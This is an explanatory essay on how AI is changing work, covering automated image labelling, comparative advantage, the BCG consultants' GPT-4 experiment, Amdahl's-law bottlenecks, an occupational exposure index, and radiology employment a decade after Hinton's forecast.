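For years, companies paid people to do simple visual tasks that computers could not. For example, about 49,000 online workers helped sort the photographs in ImageNet. Once programs had learned from such labels, they could do much of the labelling themselves.

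Meta's 2023 Segment Anything project produced a dataset of 1.1 billion outlines of objects in photographs. People first drew outlines with help from an early version of the model, which cut the time per outline from 34 to 14 seconds. After the researchers retrained the model several times on the results, it produced 99.1% of the final outlines without human help. People would have needed more than 2,000 working years to draw them all at 14 seconds each.

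Content moderation has also become largely automated. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. Tests that ask website visitors to prove they are human by picking out traffic lights have lost much of their purpose too. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported a program that solved every image test it tried from Google's widely used version.

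People therefore do a much smaller share of simple visual work than before. It is harder to tell whether fewer people do it, because labour statistics don't count image labelling separately and the total amount of labelling has grown enormously. The remaining work also seems to require more expertise. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators, according to Business Insider, and said it would greatly expand its team of specialist tutors in fields such as science and medicine.

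### Why the better worker should not do everything

Companies may keep employing people for tasks that AI does better. Economists explain this by comparative advantage, an idea David Ricardo made famous in 1817 by applying it to trade between countries. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than someone else would.

Suppose a person can write 1 report or make 2 site inspections in an hour, while an AI system can do 20 reports or 4 inspections. The AI system is better at both. But each inspection costs the AI system 5 reports that it could have written in that time, and costs the person only half a report. If a company has one of each and needs 2 inspections an hour, it can divide the work in two ways:

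| Who inspects | The person's hour | The AI system's hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 2 inspections | 20 reports | 2 inspections and 20 reports |
| The AI system | 1 report | 2 inspections and 10 reports | 2 inspections and 11 reports |

The company gets 9 more reports if the person inspects. If it can sell each report for $10, an hour of the AI system's time is worth $200. The person saves half an hour of the system's time by inspecting, so the company could pay up to $100 an hour for the person's help.

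This depends on the AI system being scarce. Suppose the company can rent as many AI systems as it likes for $6 an hour. Two inspections then cost $3, and the company won't pay a person more than that to make them. If c is the hourly cost of the AI system, and the person and the AI system do h and a inspections an hour, the highest wage that makes sense is:

w = c × h / a

The person still has a comparative advantage in inspections but can no longer make a living from them. This happens only if the cheap capacity can also be used for inspections. Writing a report takes only computing time, while a machine that inspects a building has to get there and move around. If the inspecting robot costs $80 an hour, the person can still earn up to $40 an hour, however cheap the writing becomes. Physical work may therefore keep its value longer partly because robots are expensive, even where they do the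 work well.

In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, management professor Ethan Mollick discusses a popular drawing by Tomas Pueyo, in which AI's abilities grow until even the weakest exceed people's. Pueyo concludes that it won't matter if AI remains relatively bad at some things. On the numbers above, this unevenness matters a great deal while capacity is scarce, but very little once it is cheap.

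### Consultants with and without GPT-4

Dividing work sensibly between people and AI requires knowing what AI is good at, and professionals can misjudge this. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, first released in 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested this with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They call the boundary of AI's abilities a jagged frontier because AI can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person.

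The researchers first measured the consultants' ability with a task done without AI. They then randomly assigned each consultant no AI, OpenAI's GPT-4, or GPT-4 with videos and documents on how to use it. About half the consultants had to develop a new shoe through 18 small tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Earlier trials had shown that GPT-4 could handle these.

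The other half had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with people at the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance.

| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with instruction |
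|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Quality of the answers, from 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Time to reach the last shoe task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Correct brand recommendations | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Time spent on the brand case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the recommendation, from 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more, worked 25.1% faster and produced answers that graders rated 32% higher on average. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* gives the gain as up to 40%, more than the main analysis in the published version supports. Consultants who had done worse on the first task gained the most. The advantage was slightly larger when design students with footwear experience graded all the answers again.

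On the brand case, AI lowered the share of correct answers by 19 percentage points on average. Consultants who had received instruction did worst, though the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. Graders who had not been told the right answer found recommendations more coherent when they were written with AI, even if the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judges work by how well it reads would therefore have trouble noticing the mistakes.

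The shoe result is quite strong evidence, because it covers 18 tasks and several sets of graders. The brand result comes from a single task that the researchers chose because GPT-4 failed it, so it shows that AI can mislead skilled people but not how often. A current model might well solve that task. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that other experiments also found substantial gains on simple tasks but very uneven results overall.

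### How one weak step holds back a process

Mollick, who worked on the consultant study, thinks jaggedness also limits how much companies gain from AI's strengths. Most work consists of several steps, and the whole process can't go faster than its slowest step, which he calls a bottleneck.

Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of:

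speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

Suppose a new drug takes 4 years to find and 8 more to test and get approved. If AI makes the search ten times faster, the total falls only from 12 years to 8.4. Mollick points out that trials still have to recruit and observe patients, and that the US Food and Drug Administration still requires people to review applications. Better AI models do little to speed up the trials or the review.

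The weak step can also be a small gap in what AI can do. One Useful Thing describes a study in which GPT-4.1, with the right prompts and software, reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, thorough summaries of medical research. It did in two days what would normally take about 12 years of work, and it was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email researchers for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but they still required an expert to be involved.

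Bottlenecks can make progress look slow and then sudden. If AI does 90% of a job 100 times faster, the whole job gets about nine times faster. If it then learns to do the last 10% just as fast, the speed-up jumps to 100. In Mollick's example, language models could summarise a book well, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. When Google released a much better image generator in late 2025, its software could draw whole slides as pictures. Developers look for such weak points, so they may soon fix a bottleneck that seems permanent.

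Under both his argument and comparative advantage, people still have work, but for different reasons. In the inspection example, AI could do the person's task but was more useful elsewhere. At a bottleneck, AI can't do the task, so making AI cheaper doesn't lower the person's pay and may raise it, because more work piles up at that step.

### Rating occupations by Erdil's theory

Schaal's October 2025 index is meant to predict which occupations AI will affect most without relying on what current models can do. One of its four factors is the variation between workers, which Erdil proposed as a sign of how little evolution has improved a skill. Another is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people find hard to put into words. A task gets a 2 if it needs little tacit knowledge and a 0 if it needs years of experience. The other three factors mostly rise together, and this one tends to fall as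 they rise.

A management task could therefore score 0 for tacit knowledge but 2 each for variation, data and the absence of any special advantage of the human brain, which would still give it a high average of 1.5 out of 2. Schaal lists online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers and market research analysts among the most exposed occupations, and riggers, power-line repairers and oilfield labourers among the least. Pharmacy technicians also came out near the top, but the ratings from the three AI models differed more for them than for any other job.

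In Schaal's scores, better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to AI, so if AI replaces workers, it might reduce wage inequality. Older indices, from before language models, mostly give different results, and three of them are negatively correlated with Schaal's scores. Part of Schaal's result may come from the instructions to the models, which gave plumbing repairs as an example of a task where the brain has a large advantage and writing software documentation as one where it has almost none.

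Schaal didn't test the index against changes in employment, but cites two studies that allow a rough check. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 13% relative fall in employment among young workers in the most exposed American occupations. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap between these workers and their peers at 19%, but found no widespread job losses. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that firms that adopted AI cut their hiring of early-career workers by 22% from 2023. In both studies, the losses are in the kind of office work that the index rates as exposed, which counts in its favour.

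This check is weaker than it looks. Both studies used the earlier index of time savings from GPT-4, which correlates with Schaal's at 0.72, so the two indexes share only about half of their variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52). The losses also fall on young workers, but an index with one score per occupation cannot distinguish a trainee from a senior colleague. Tacit knowledge could explain why young workers fare worse, because people acquire it on the job, but then it matters more than the equal weighting implies. Neither study shows that companies need fewer managers, who are near the top of the index.

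The scores are public, so economists could find out which of the four factors best predicts changes in employment. If data and tacit knowledge predicted these changes well and variation between workers predicted them poorly, the evolutionary part of Erdil's theory would add little to employment forecasts.

### Radiology after ten years of forecasts

Radiology, the interpretation of X-rays and other scans, looked like an early test of these ideas. The images are digital, the questions are often clear, and hospitals hold millions of past examples. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better within five years, or ten at most.

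The ten years have now passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, according to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). There were 7,469 job postings in May 2026, and the average salary in 2025 was $571,000, up 9% in a year. Hinton has since said he was speaking only about analysing images.

The record is mixed even on that narrower claim. CheXNet, a 2017 model, detected pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the FDA had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. But Mousa explains that most of these models look for one condition in one type of scan, and that accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital whose images the developers didn't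 use.

Doctors also sometimes use the software badly. In a 2004 trial, specialists using software that marks suspicious areas on breast scans found barely half of the cancers, while others reading the same scans without it found 68%. Many seem to have taken the lack of a mark as a sign that the scan was clean. Like the consultants with GPT-4, they did worse because they trusted a tool where it was weak.

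A more accurate AI system does not make the doctor redundant. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung while radiologists find 90%. If their misses were independent, the two together would miss 0.5%, a tenth of what the tool would miss alone. In practice both will often miss the same faint nodules, so the gain would be smaller. There is no gain if the doctor always accepts the tool's results.

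Radiologists may spend most of their day on work other than reading images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, talking to other doctors, teaching and doing similar work. If AI took over all the reading, each radiologist could handle about 56% more scans, by Amdahl's law (1 / 0.64 ≈ 1.56).

Demand has also grown, with radiologists' case loads rising by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists read scans much faster, but doctors ordered so many more scans that no radiologists lost their jobs. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use increases the total amount people use.

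On these figures, the number of radiologists could still fall. The startup Rad AI says its software saves radiologists close to an hour per shift. If every radiologist saved one hour in eight, a 25% heavier case load would still require 9% more radiologists. If AI took over all the reading, the same case load would require 20% fewer. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Automating all the reading would make someone who spends 90% of the day on it ten times as fast, and demand is unlikely to grow that much.

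For now, law and insurance keep people in charge. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. Many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes alone. One exception is IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs for damage from diabetes without a doctor. Its maker accepts liability for its mistakes, but only for adults with clear images and no earlier diagnosis.

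Some hospital managers think these rules are now the main obstacle. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, as saying the hospitals could immediately replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI, but disagrees with him. Counting radiologists can't settle the question, because the rules would keep their numbers up whether or not Katz is right.

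### How slowly institutions change

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that even a breakthrough takes a long time to spread, because the surrounding infrastructure isn't ready. Electric power took about 40 years to replace steam in factories, whose owners had to rearrange their buildings and machines to benefit from it. The paper concludes that society doesn't need to predict AI's abilities, because it has plenty of time to react once they exist.

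His other example, self-driving cars, supports his point less well, since Waymo was delayed for so long largely because its cars couldn't yet drive well enough. Radiology is a better example, because rules clearly restrict the use of AI there.

Adoption has been much faster where it doesn't depend on licences, insurers or buildings. Social media companies could automate moderation without asking a regulator, and a programmer can start using a coding tool in an afternoon. The fall in hiring of young workers that Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found began within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If AI caused even part of that fall, people entering those jobs did not have decades to adapt.

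Over the next few years, the applications most likely to grow are those that do tasks people find slow or impossible, that developers can deliver as software, and that companies can adopt without outside approval. Examples include searching large amounts of text, routine programming and analysing scientific data. In medicine and law, AI will probably spread first as a tool for drafting and checking, with a licensed person signing the result. Sales of household robots are starting from almost nothing, so they could grow quickly in percentage terms and still remain small unless the robots become much cheaper and more reliable.

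The applications most likely to shrink are those that exist because AI is weak at something. Simple image labelling and the picture tests that websites use to check that visitors are human are already losing their purpose. Some specialized AI products may also become unnecessary. A hospital that now needs dozens of radiology programs, one for each condition, would have little reason to keep them if a single general model could describe the whole scan.
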